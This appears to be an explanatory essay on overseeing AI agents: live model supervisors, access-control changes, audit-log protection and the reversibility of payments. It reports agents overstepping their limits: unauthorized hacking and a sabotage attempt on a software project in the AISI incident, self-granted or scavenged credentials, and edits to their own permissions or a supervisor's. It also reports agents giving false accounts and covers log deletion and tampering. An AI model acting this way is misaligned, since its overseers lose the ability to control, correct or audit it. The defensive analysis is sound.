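A model can watch every action without getting tired. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested five models as live supervisors of other agents in a simulated back office for an online retailer. The agents looked up orders and policies, then issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted inventory and emailed customers. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it with another. It could intervene only once per run. This arrangement is an approval gate operated by a model, although the supervisor has to follow the whole run much as a live watcher would.

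Each supervisor saw 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without being told which were which. To measure an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the office to its state just before the agent's action, then let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement and five times from the original action. The gain is the difference between the two success rates, so a supervisor gets no credit for runs the agent would have rescued by itself.

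Four of the five took a second test on the same 62 failures. This time they saw the whole run, learned that it had failed, and chose one action to change.

| AI supervisor | Failing runs where it intervened | Gain live (points) | Gain afterwards (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | Not compared | 3 of 25 |
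| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, so they were good at noticing trouble. They were worse at fixing it, and even the best raised the success rate on failing runs by less than half.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them. It scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when reviewing afterwards, the only gap among the four models too large to put down to chance. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with less than half for the other supervisors. An agent can read the right policy and still issue the wrong refund twenty steps later. When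 GPT-6.1 Sol could see the whole run, it placed its correction closer to the mistake.

A company that chooses a supervisor for its ability to explain past failures could therefore pick the wrong one. But one model's gap is weak evidence for a general pattern. Canale and Soulis also tested only AI supervisors, not people, on honest mistakes in a simulated office, and the supervised agents were small models.

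The mix of runs also made the supervisors look better than they would in real use, because about 70% of the runs were going to fail. Suppose only 10 runs in 1,000 go wrong in real use. A supervisor with Claude Haiku 5.5's false alarm rate, the lowest of the five, would interrupt about 40 of the 990 good runs, or four false alarms for every real failure. GPT-6 Luna's rate would produce more than 300 false alarms. A person who has to look into each alarm may soon start dismissing them, as some developers did with the sabotage warnings.

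An agent that hides what it is doing is even harder to supervise. A supervisor who watches only its actions will miss some misbehavior, because a harmful action can look just like a harmless one.

### An attempt that an outsider caught

In July 2026, agents misbehaved while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine test of their hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

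AISI took up to three days to notice the misbehavior, which began on July 25, but it stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on July 28. It found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic leaving the test systems. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and is tightening control of internet access.

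The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

The maintainer wasn't supervising the agent and couldn't see what else it was doing. AISI writes that in several cases success or failure had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and research on monitoring gives little reason to rely on vigilance. But the maintainer was better placed to notice a problem than someone scanning a log, because the request came from a stranger, it concerned a project the maintainer knew well, and the code couldn't be added until somebody accepted it.

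## Why should access-control changes be decided beforehand?

A supervisor can usually cancel a permission with a single command, but can't undo what someone has already done with it. An agent can use new access within seconds to copy data or create other ways in, and the access may keep working for an hour or more after a supervisor cancels it. Changes that widen access therefore need approval before they take effect, although one approval can cover a whole class of routine changes.

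### Accounts, roles and tokens

Access control determines what each person and program can do on a computer system. Each has an account, which the system uses to identify it. A permission lets an account do a particular thing, such as read the files in one folder. Administrators usually group permissions into roles that match jobs, so anyone with the "billing viewer" role, for example, gets every permission in it.

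A person or program signs in to an account with a credential, such as a password or secret key. Many systems then issue a token, which the program attaches to each request instead of signing in again. Some tokens expire within an hour or so, while others, like the one the agent found in the PocketOS case, last much longer.

An access-control change is any change to this arrangement, such as giving an account a new role, creating a key, sharing a folder or editing the access rules. Agents are subject to the same rules as people. *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers "users or processes acting on behalf of users".

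### How agents end up with too much access

Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, but an automatic check caught the mismatch and blocked the change. Without the check, someone who was only meant to read invoices could have deleted servers or created new administrators.

Another agent at Anthropic did complete a harmful action. It uploaded an engineer's authentication token for GitHub, a site where developers store code, to an internal computing cluster. Anyone who could read the token there might have been able to act as that engineer. No role or permission had changed, so a supervisor who reviewed only those settings would have found nothing wrong.

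In a third example, adapted from the same incident log, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking for permission, it began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens, which might have been meant for different jobs. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude Didn't Go Rogue, Permissions Did* points out that an agent with broad permission to read files can accumulate access this way. Using a credential that nobody gave the agent should therefore count as an access-control change, even though the administrator's settings stay the same.

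Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness, where an agent tries to help but takes more initiative than the user intended. Its examples don't show how common this is. In a SailPoint survey, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed systems without authorization, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. SailPoint sells identity-security software and so has an interest in such findings, but the figure suggests that the problem isn't confined to Anthropic.

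### What remains after the permission is gone

Suppose the agent tidying the shared drive can also change who has access to each folder. At 10:00 it can't open a payroll folder, so it makes its own account a drive administrator. The office manager notices at 10:20 and removes the role. The list of administrators now matches the list from 9:59, and anyone comparing them would conclude that the manager had fully reversed the change.

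But the agent has had 20 minutes to use the role. It got access in order to finish a task, so it probably opened the payroll folder immediately. It may also have moved or deleted files that it couldn't reach before, and removing the role doesn't restore them.

The agent could also have used its administrator role to create access that can remain after the role is removed. It might have set up a second account, made a key for a nightly script, or shared a folder through a link that works without signing in. If the agent created two accounts and each of those created two more, the manager has six extra accounts to find, and none of them appear in the alert about the original change.

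This problem arises only if the new access includes the power to grant access to others. NIST distinguishes between discretionary access control, under which an account may be able to grant its privileges to others or change the access rules, and mandatory access control, which forbids both unless the policy explicitly allows them. A role that can read every file but can't grant access endangers the data, but it is much easier to revoke than an administrator's role.

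An intrusion in July 2026 illustrates how much work the clean-up can involve. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems, widened its access and collected credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

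Hugging Face and OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The agent took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. At that average pace, an agent would take more than 50 actions in the office manager's 20 minutes. The incident shows why removing one permission may be only the start of the repair, but it doesn't test approval gates, because an intruder doesn't submit its actions for approval.

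No one can recall data that has already left an organization's systems. NIST notes that organizations can directly protect information only while it is inside their own systems. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it.

Data can also reach the wrong people inside a company. ITPro reports that a Meta employee used an agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice and, for more than two hours, exposed large amounts of data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though it told *The Guardian* that "no user data was mishandled".

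In this incident, a person made the harmful change on an agent's advice. A gate on the agent's tool calls would have prevented the change only if it had held back the agent's forum post. Companies that want to prevent this kind of exposure need to check changes to sensitive access, whether a person or an agent makes them.

### How long does revocation take?

Cancelling access often takes effect late because of how services check tokens. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, describes this for Microsoft's sign-in system. When a program presents an ordinary access token, the service checks the token's signature and reads its expiry time and permissions from the token itself. It doesn't check the sign-in system for changes, so a cancelled permission can remain usable until the token expires.

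Suppose the shared drive works this way, and the agent receives a one-hour token at 10:05 that lists its new administrator permissions. If the manager removes the role at 10:20, the agent can still read payroll files until 11:05. Removing the role sooner would have helped only if the manager had done so before 10:05.

Even without old tokens, an access change takes time to spread through a large cloud system. The main cloud providers publish delays for their services in Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* and Amazon Web Services' *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

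| Provider | Change | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Editing a policy that grants or denies access | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud | Adding or removing a member of a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Microsoft | Disabling an account, where services receive immediate notice | Up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft | Changing group membership | Up to one day |
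| AWS | Ending a role's active sessions | Allows about 30 seconds for the change to spread |

These are the providers' own estimates. Google Cloud says that adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them, so a mistaken grant can take effect faster than its reversal.

Microsoft's two delays differ because services such as Exchange and SharePoint, which handle email and files, can receive immediate notice of certain "critical events". These include disabling an account, resetting its password and revoking all of a user's sessions, but not removing someone from a group. A supervisor who only reverses an agent's group change could wait up to a day for it to take effect, while one who also revokes the agent's sessions can usually cut the agent off within minutes. Services that don't receive these notices don't react until the token expires. For example, Microsoft says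 that without the notices Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions where services receive notices, because those services can reject a token early. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) compares this with a normal lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes and cautions that longer isn't necessarily better. If a notice fails to arrive, a 28-hour token leaves the supervisor much worse off than a one-hour token.

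Old tokens are less of a problem on AWS. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, a change to a role's permissions also applies to temporary credentials that AWS issued earlier. This matters because sessions can last 12 hours. But a supervisor can still make a mistake by ending a role's active sessions, which blocks everyone who was using the role. An agent that is still allowed to use the role can start a new session more than about 30 seconds later and carry on.

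A rule that blocks sessions by their start time doesn't affect long-term keys, which aren't tied to a session. The supervisor has to remove the agent's right to use the role, end its sessions, and then look for any keys it created. Ending the sessions also interrupts every legitimate user of that role, and they may lose unsaved work.

### When an agent changes the limits on itself

An agent that can edit its own permissions can remove the requirement to ask for approval. Suppose an office manager requires approval for every deletion, and the agent changes that setting while fixing an unrelated error. The edit deletes nothing, but every later deletion goes ahead without approval. If the manager reviews settings once a week, the agent may have deleted thousands of files before the manager sees the change.

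Under Anthropic's default rules, Claude Code's automatic check should block changes to the agent's own permission settings. The same group of rules covers installing login keys and scheduled jobs, which can give a program access after its current task ends.

There is little public evidence of agents rewriting their own rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described an agent that received a company's security policy and promptly rewrote it. This is only an anecdote, since CrowdStrike sells protection against such problems and the report doesn't name the company.

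An agent could also remove its supervisor's access, perhaps because the supervisor's account looks unused during a holiday. On AWS, for instance, ending a role's sessions requires permission to edit that role's policies. A supervisor who has lost that permission may see what the agent is doing but be unable to stop it.

Another administrator can restore the manager's access, but not always immediately. Microsoft says that an account disabled and immediately re-enabled typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. A company should therefore keep at least one administrator account that no agent can change and that someone can reach quickly.

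### Are there too many grants to approve?

Large organizations change permissions constantly as people join, leave and move between projects. An administrator who had to approve every change would soon develop approval fatigue. Reviewing everything afterwards isn't dependable either. A survey reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) found that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every agent action.

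Most of the approvals become unnecessary if agents start with narrower access. The principle of least privilege is that each account should have only the permissions its task requires. The tidying agent needs to read, rename and move files and put them in the trash. It doesn't need permission to change who else can open them, and without that permission it couldn't have made itself an administrator.

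Permissions can also expire. NIST suggests restricting when an account works, for example to certain days, hours or lengths of time. A permission that expires at 6 p.m. can't stay active for months after everyone has forgotten it, provided the tokens issued under it expire too. But an expiry time doesn't prevent harm in the first few minutes.

For routine grants, people can approve a role and the conditions for receiving it, then let software assign it. If an agent can assign only five approved roles, none of which is an administrator role, it can't respond to a request for billing access by granting control of the whole account, though it can still assign the wrong role. NIST warns that roles increase risk when they include more access than people need, so someone has to keep the approved roles narrow.

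Suppose a company makes 300 access grants a week. Approving them all at 33 seconds each takes two and three-quarter hours. If approved roles cover 285 of them, an administrator can spend the same time on the other 15, or 11 minutes each.

The person or program that requests access should not also approve it. This is an example of separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job so that nobody controls all of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's guidance on separation of duties. The guidance includes having different people administer access and audit functions, so that whoever grants access can't also control the record of it.

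### When one approval isn't enough

For the most powerful changes, a company can require dual authorization, which means two people must approve an action before it can run. NIST describes this in control AC-3(2), for "privileged commands" and other actions an organization chooses. Under NIST's definition, reproduced in Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.15*, a command is privileged if it controls, monitors or administers a system, including its security functions. The definition covers commands that a person starts through a process working on their behalf, which would include many commands from agents.

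Dual authorization mainly defends against insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. It helps against an agent's mistakes only if both people check the request. If two approvers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 59.6%, the rate in Yan's experiment, together they would catch about 84%. If the second person approves because the first one did, the second approval delays the change without catching any more mistakes.

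Another NIST control, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, addresses competence. When changes to selected parts of a system require dual authorization, both people need the skill to tell whether the proposed change correctly carries out what the organization approved. An agent's proposal with one person's approval doesn't qualify as dual authorization, because only one person has judged it.

Finding two people also takes time, and NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of that delay where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A company can avoid much of this problem by requiring two people to widen access but only one to cut it off. For emergencies that require wider access, NIST's catalog includes an audited override that only certain roles can use, under conditions set in advance.

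### Which changes can wait for review?

An access-control change can safely be reviewed after it takes effect if the worst thing it allows before the review can still be repaired. The policy below applies this test to some common changes.

| Change | When people decide |
|---|---|
| Removing unused access that someone can restore within minutes | Afterwards |
| Letting an agent read non-confidential files for one day | Afterwards |
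| Giving a qualified person an approved role | In advance, once for the role |
| Sharing confidential files with an outsider | Before each change |
| Granting full administrative control or changing the access rules | Before each change, with two people |
| Changing the agent's own permissions or its supervisor's | Before each change, with two people |

Removing access is usually safer than granting it, partly because an employee who wrongly loses access to a folder will complain, while one who wrongly gains it may never mention it.

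An account that has been inactive for six months may still be needed, for example by a program that prepares tax forms once a year. If an agent removes the account's access in July and nobody notices until the forms are due in January, even restoring it quickly may not prevent a missed deadline.

Suspending access is safer than deleting it. If an agent deletes a secret key, every program that relied on it will stop working until an administrator creates a new key and gives it to the program. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that on AWS the administrator must also save the new secret immediately, because nobody can retrieve it later. If the agent suspends the key instead, the supervisor can undo the change much more easily.

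## Why can the deletion of audit logs not wait for review?

Anyone who reviews an agent's work afterwards depends on a record of it. If the agent deletes that record, reviewers can't use it to find earlier mistakes, and often can't tell that anything was deleted. A person therefore needs to approve or reject the deletion before it happens, unless a complete copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach.

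The argument has four steps:

1. A supervisor who wasn't watching learns what the agent did from its log.
2. The supervisor can repair a mistake only after finding it.
3. If the agent deletes the log, the supervisor can't find the mistakes it covered, including those that are still easy to repair.
4. The entry for the deletion is usually in the same log, so a later review of the deletion fails for the same reason.

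If the tidying agent deletes the signed contract on Monday and its own log on Wednesday, the contract is still in the trash on Friday. The office manager could restore it in seconds but, without the log, has no reason to look for it.

The cost of wrongly deleting an audit log depends on how much the log covered. In the earlier invented example of file edits, one edit in a thousand is wrong, a repair costs $50 and an unrepaired mistake costs $200. If a supervisor uses a log of 10,000 edits to catch nine of the ten mistakes, the total cost is $650. If the log is deleted and nobody can find any of them, the total is $2,000, so the deletion costs $1,350. An approver who refused only 13.6% of wrong deletion requests would save about $184 per wrong request on average. At 50 cents per approval, asking first is worthwhile if more than about one request in 370 is wrong. The true loss would be somewhat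 smaller, because people would discover some mistakes without the log when they needed the files.

Losing a log can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a fictional firm which states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, no record of approval survives, because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", since neither the firm nor an auditor can show whether anyone approved the email.

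Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for the deleted logs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% say it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% say it gave a false account.

### Four ways to lose a record

Deletion is only one way to damage a log, and a gate that looks only for delete commands will miss the others.

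| Change | What a reviewer sees later | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting entries | A gap, if the reviewer knows what should be there | Only from a copy |
| Altering entries | Often nothing unusual | Only from a copy, once someone notices |
| Switching logging off | A quiet period, as if the agent had been idle | No, because nobody recorded the events |
| Shortening retention | A small change to a setting | Yes, until the next automatic clean-up, and then only from a copy |

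Alterations to a log are hard to spot by reading it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making one careful change to each of 115 records of coding-agent runs, such as reporting a failed test as passed. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

Of the ways to delete audit logs, shortening the retention period can destroy the most entries and still look the least alarming. If an agent changes "keep for 365 days" to "keep for 7 days", nothing disappears until the clean-up program runs that night. The program then removes 358 days of entries, even though the agent never issued a delete command.

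People sometimes have good reasons to switch logging off. 1996fanrui, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reported in *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year* that its local logs could quickly wear out a solid-state drive. Those were feedback logs, but an agent asked to protect the drive might switch off every log it found, including audit logs.

### An agent told to free disk space

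Safety evaluations have found models that hid their actions, but an agent can also delete a log without meaning to hide anything. Suppose the server behind the shared drive is almost full, and an administrator tells the agent to free 20 GB. The agent finds 12 GB of old installers and 9 GB of logs that nobody has opened for months. It deletes both and accurately reports that it has removed old installers and log files.

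Those logs included the record of the agent's own tool calls. A week later a lawyer can't find the signed contract. It is still in the trash, but the agent renamed it before deleting it, and the trash holds 1,500 files. The log would have shown the new name. Without it, someone has to open the files one by one before the trash empties.

Log files are an obvious target for a clean-up because most of their contents are worthless. The Eclectic Light Company's *Please don’t delete your logs* (2025) explains that log folders on a Mac can take up several gigabytes and that they mix important records, such as disk check results, with entries of little value. Implexa's *disk cleanup*, a set of instructions for the agent software OpenClaw, tells the agent to clear OpenClaw's own gateway logs, the Linux system journal and the file that records failed logins. It suggests doing this weekly or when the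 disk is more than 80% full. That is reasonable on a hobbyist's machine, but a company might need those files to investigate a break-in.

Advice for protecting an audit log can lead an agent to delete files near it. When Linux's audit program warns that it is low on disk space, the first remedy in Red Hat's *Why does auditd report "Audit daemon is low on disk space"* is to clear "unwanted files" from /var, the part of the disk where Linux normally keeps its logs. An agent has to guess which files are unwanted, though a person would probably know.

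Harmless instructions can lead agents to do serious damage. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for innocent wordings of computer tasks that would make an agent act unsafely. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account enabled password login for the whole system. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older model, the search succeeded in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios. That figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the program kept rewording each task until something went wrong.

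A large accidental deletion can also delete the audit log. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that an agent asked to clear junk from a developer's computer deleted 700 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to cover the same case but describes the task differently. Codex keeps its feedback log in the user's home directory, so deleting that directory would also delete the log.

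Refusing to delete anything isn't safe either, because a full disk can stop logging. Trend Micro's *Warning* explains that the company's security software keeps protecting a computer whose disk is full but stops recording events. NIST lists three things a system might do when log storage runs out: overwrite the oldest records, stop recording, or shut down. NIST also describes a warning sent when storage reaches a chosen level. If log deletions need approval, that warning has to come early enough for someone to approve or refuse a deletion before the disk fills up.

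### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In control AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", NIST tells organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen people when they detect any of these. The control also covers log settings, so it applies to switching logging off or shortening retention. Seven optional enhancements add specific defenses.

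Append-only storage lets a program add entries but not change or remove them. If an ordinary setting enforces this, an administrator or an agent with administrator rights can usually turn it off. The strictest version in AU-9 is hardware that physically can't be rewritten, such as a recordable CD. A USB drive with a write-protect switch doesn't qualify, because someone can flip the switch.

A second defense is to store the log on a different machine. NIST suggests a physically separate system, so that whoever breaks into the first doesn't automatically control the records. It also suggests a different operating system, so that one software flaw is less likely to expose both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity center wants logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. The separation works only if the agent has no credentials for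 the second machine and can't find any. Even then, if the server copies its log only on the hour, an agent that deletes the local log at 2:55 destroys 55 minutes of entries, including the record of the deletion.

With a retention lock, a storage service blocks any attempt to delete or overwrite a file before a set date. In the strictest form, even the account's owner can't shorten the period. The drawback is that the company can't remove anything it logged by mistake, such as a customer's password, until the date passes.

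### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses one in a gateway that allows or refuses agents' tool calls:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, n is the entry's number, and hₙ is its hash. The hashes in this example are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

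| n | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the contracts folder | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Agent deletes contract_v2.pdf | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | Agent reports that it has finished | e94b | 20d6 |

If someone changes "deletes" to "renames" in entry 2, a program that checks the chain recomputes that entry's hash and gets 5f08, which doesn't match the stored e94b. If the person also replaces e94b with 5f08 in entry 2, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists e94b as the previous hash. Removing entry 2 leaves a jump in the numbering from 1 to 3.

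The check misses some changes. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onward, producing a consistent chain that ends in a different hash, such as b3f7. Removing only entry 3 also leaves a consistent chain. To detect either change, reviewers need a copy of the original final hash, 20d6, stored where the person changing the log can't alter it. Kodathala suggests locked storage or a public append-only log.

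A hash chain also cannot restore a deleted entry, because nobody can work backward from a hash such as e94b to the words "Agent deletes contract_v2.pdf". If someone kept an old copy of the log, an investigator can use the hashes to confirm that the copy is genuine. A company that relies on the chain alone may find out that an entry is missing but have no way to recover what it contained.

### Two people for a deletion

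NIST's enhancement AU-9(5) requires dual authorization, the approval of two authorized people, before anyone can move or delete the audit information an organization chooses. It includes moving because a misplaced log may be as hard to find as a deleted one. It doesn't mention altering records or switching logging off. A separate enhancement limits who can manage logging, and another gives chosen administrators read-only access to the records.

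Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces NIST's catalog, doesn't list AU-9(5) under any of NIST's baselines (its standard sets of controls), so an organization that follows a baseline would have to add it separately. A company that lets an agent manage its servers has good reason to do so.

Requiring two administrators to approve a deletion helps only if the request makes clear what would be lost. Both would probably approve a request to "delete 9 GB of old files". They need to know that the files are audit logs, which agents and dates the logs cover, and whether another copy exists.

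### When is deleting a local log safe?

If another system holds a complete copy that the agent can't change, deleting the local log is reversible, because a supervisor can restore the file or read the copy. The agent could then clear the disk first and notify someone afterwards, provided the deletion appears in the remote record.

The remote copy must be complete at the moment of deletion, so last night's backup isn't enough because it lacks any entries written since. A hash chain makes completeness easy to check. If both copies pass verification and end in the same hash, 20d6, the remote copy contains every entry in the local one. A program can compare the hashes before each deletion, allow the deletion if they match, and hold it for a person if they don't. With this check, the agent in the disk-space example could have freed its 20 GB without interrupting anyone.

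The company also has to protect the remaining copy more strictly than before, because once the local log is gone, deleting the remote one cannot be undone.

### Deleting logs lawfully

Companies can't keep every log forever, because logs often contain personal data that privacy rules may require them to erase. NIST tells organizations to keep audit records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes, which include answering subpoenas. It also suggests limiting the personal information that goes into a log, which leaves less to erase later.

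Scheduled deletion doesn't need two people to approve each run. ATO Pathways, a site that lists security requirements, includes one for operating systems that requires dual authorization to move or delete audit information, except as part of "an authorized automatic process". People can approve the schedule once, and software can then delete whatever has reached its expiry date. An agent may safely start that job, but it shouldn't be able to change the dates or add files to the list. The schedule also needs an exception for disputes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest keeping records for a limited time and preserving selected ones once a dispute begins.

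Changing any entry in a hash chain breaks the chain, so one person's data can't simply be erased from it. Kodathala solves this by encrypting the sensitive contents and leaving them out of the chain, which covers only a hash of the contents and the decision about the tool call. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the row, and records the erasure as a new entry. The chain still passes its check, and an auditor can see that the gateway allowed a certain call on a certain day.

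This may not erase everything. If the contents were short and predictable, such as a phone number, anyone with the hash could try every possible number until one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and destroying that value at the end, would prevent this.

### What even a complete log can't do

A log can be false even if nobody has altered it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record. They then added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding agent aider and made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

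Records can lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Copying such a record to a locked server does not restore the missing content.

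As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a separate program that records what passes between the harness and the model and which processes the agent starts. Comparing this second record with the first exposed all 28 false records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Companies often already have a second record of what an agent did, such as a mail server's list of the messages the agent sent.

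Even an accurate log only records what happened. Shi and DiFranzo studied 63 public documents about agent systems (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation) and noted which safeguards each clearly described.

| Safeguard | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
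| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

They warn that "observability can become a substitute for accountability", meaning that people may mistake seeing an action for being able to answer for it. A company might point to its detailed logs when a customer complains, even though nobody can stop the agent, reverse the action or consider the complaint.

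The counts don't show how many real systems lack these safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo looked only at public documents, chose ones with plenty of technical detail, and report no independent check of their coding. Someone writing a research paper on how agents use tools also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the pattern was the same in the 17 other sources, of which nine clearly described traces, one a checkpoint and none a way to recover.

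The person who needs a remedy may not have access to the log. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's seat, the airline's log may show which request did it and when. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action a reference number that the people it affects can quote, and naming an organization that must review the complaint. The passenger could then challenge the cancellation without seeing the airline's log.

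## Which payments and trades can be taken back?

A mistaken trade normally stands, but a bank can usually take back a mistaken payment while the money is still inside the bank. Once the money has left, the sender needs the recipient's cooperation or a court order to get it back. Large payments therefore need a check before they go out. An agent can make thousands of small payments as easily as one large one, so the check has to cover the running total too.

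### Settlement and finality

A payment starts as an order from the payer. Banks exchange messages about it, and settlement occurs when the money moves from one bank to the other. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer", or the discharge of an obligation under the contract.

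A payment order can become irrevocable before the money moves. Switzerland's *Financial Market Infrastructure Ordinance* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2015) requires each payment system to specify when an order becomes irrevocable and when the payment settles. A supervisor who wants to cancel an agent's payment has to act before the order becomes irrevocable.

Making payments final protects the recipient. A car dealer who hands over the keys needs to know that the buyer can't take the money back that evening. Making every payment reversible for a month would help people who supervise agents, but it would shift the risk to everyone the agents pay.

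Even when a payment is final, the recipient may have no right to keep the money. The recipient must then return it with a second payment, which compensates for the first without cancelling it.

### How long can each kind of payment be reversed?

The main payment systems differ enormously in who can reverse a payment and for how long.

| Payment or trade | Who can reverse it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
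| Entry between a bank's own accounts | The bank | No outside deadline |
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank, on listed grounds, though the merchant can contest it | Often 120 days |
| US transfer through ACH | The sender, for listed errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days after settlement |
| Euro direct debit | The payer, without giving a reason | Eight weeks |
| US wire transfer through Fedwire | Nobody, though the sender can ask for the money back | None once the receiving bank has been paid |
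| US instant payment through FedNow | Nobody, though the sender's bank can request a return | None after settlement, which takes seconds |
| US share trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly erroneous | Requests are usually due within 30 minutes |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Nobody, though the recipient can send it back | None once the network has confirmed it |

The ACH network carries most American payrolls and bill payments. Reversing an ACH payment takes the money back out of the recipient's account, so the reversal can fail if the recipient has already spent the money.

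Card disputes mainly cover fraud and merchants' failures. If an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers it, the shop has done nothing wrong, so a refund depends on its returns policy. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases by AI as murky.

FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, runs around the clock and gives recipients full access to the money immediately, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026). The service includes a standard message for requesting a return, but the law firm McGlinchey describes the payments as irrevocable. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), the recipient's bank can agree to receive a payment without yet accepting or rejecting it, with a target deadline of midnight on its next business day. The sender can't count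 on this delay because the choice is up to the recipient's bank.

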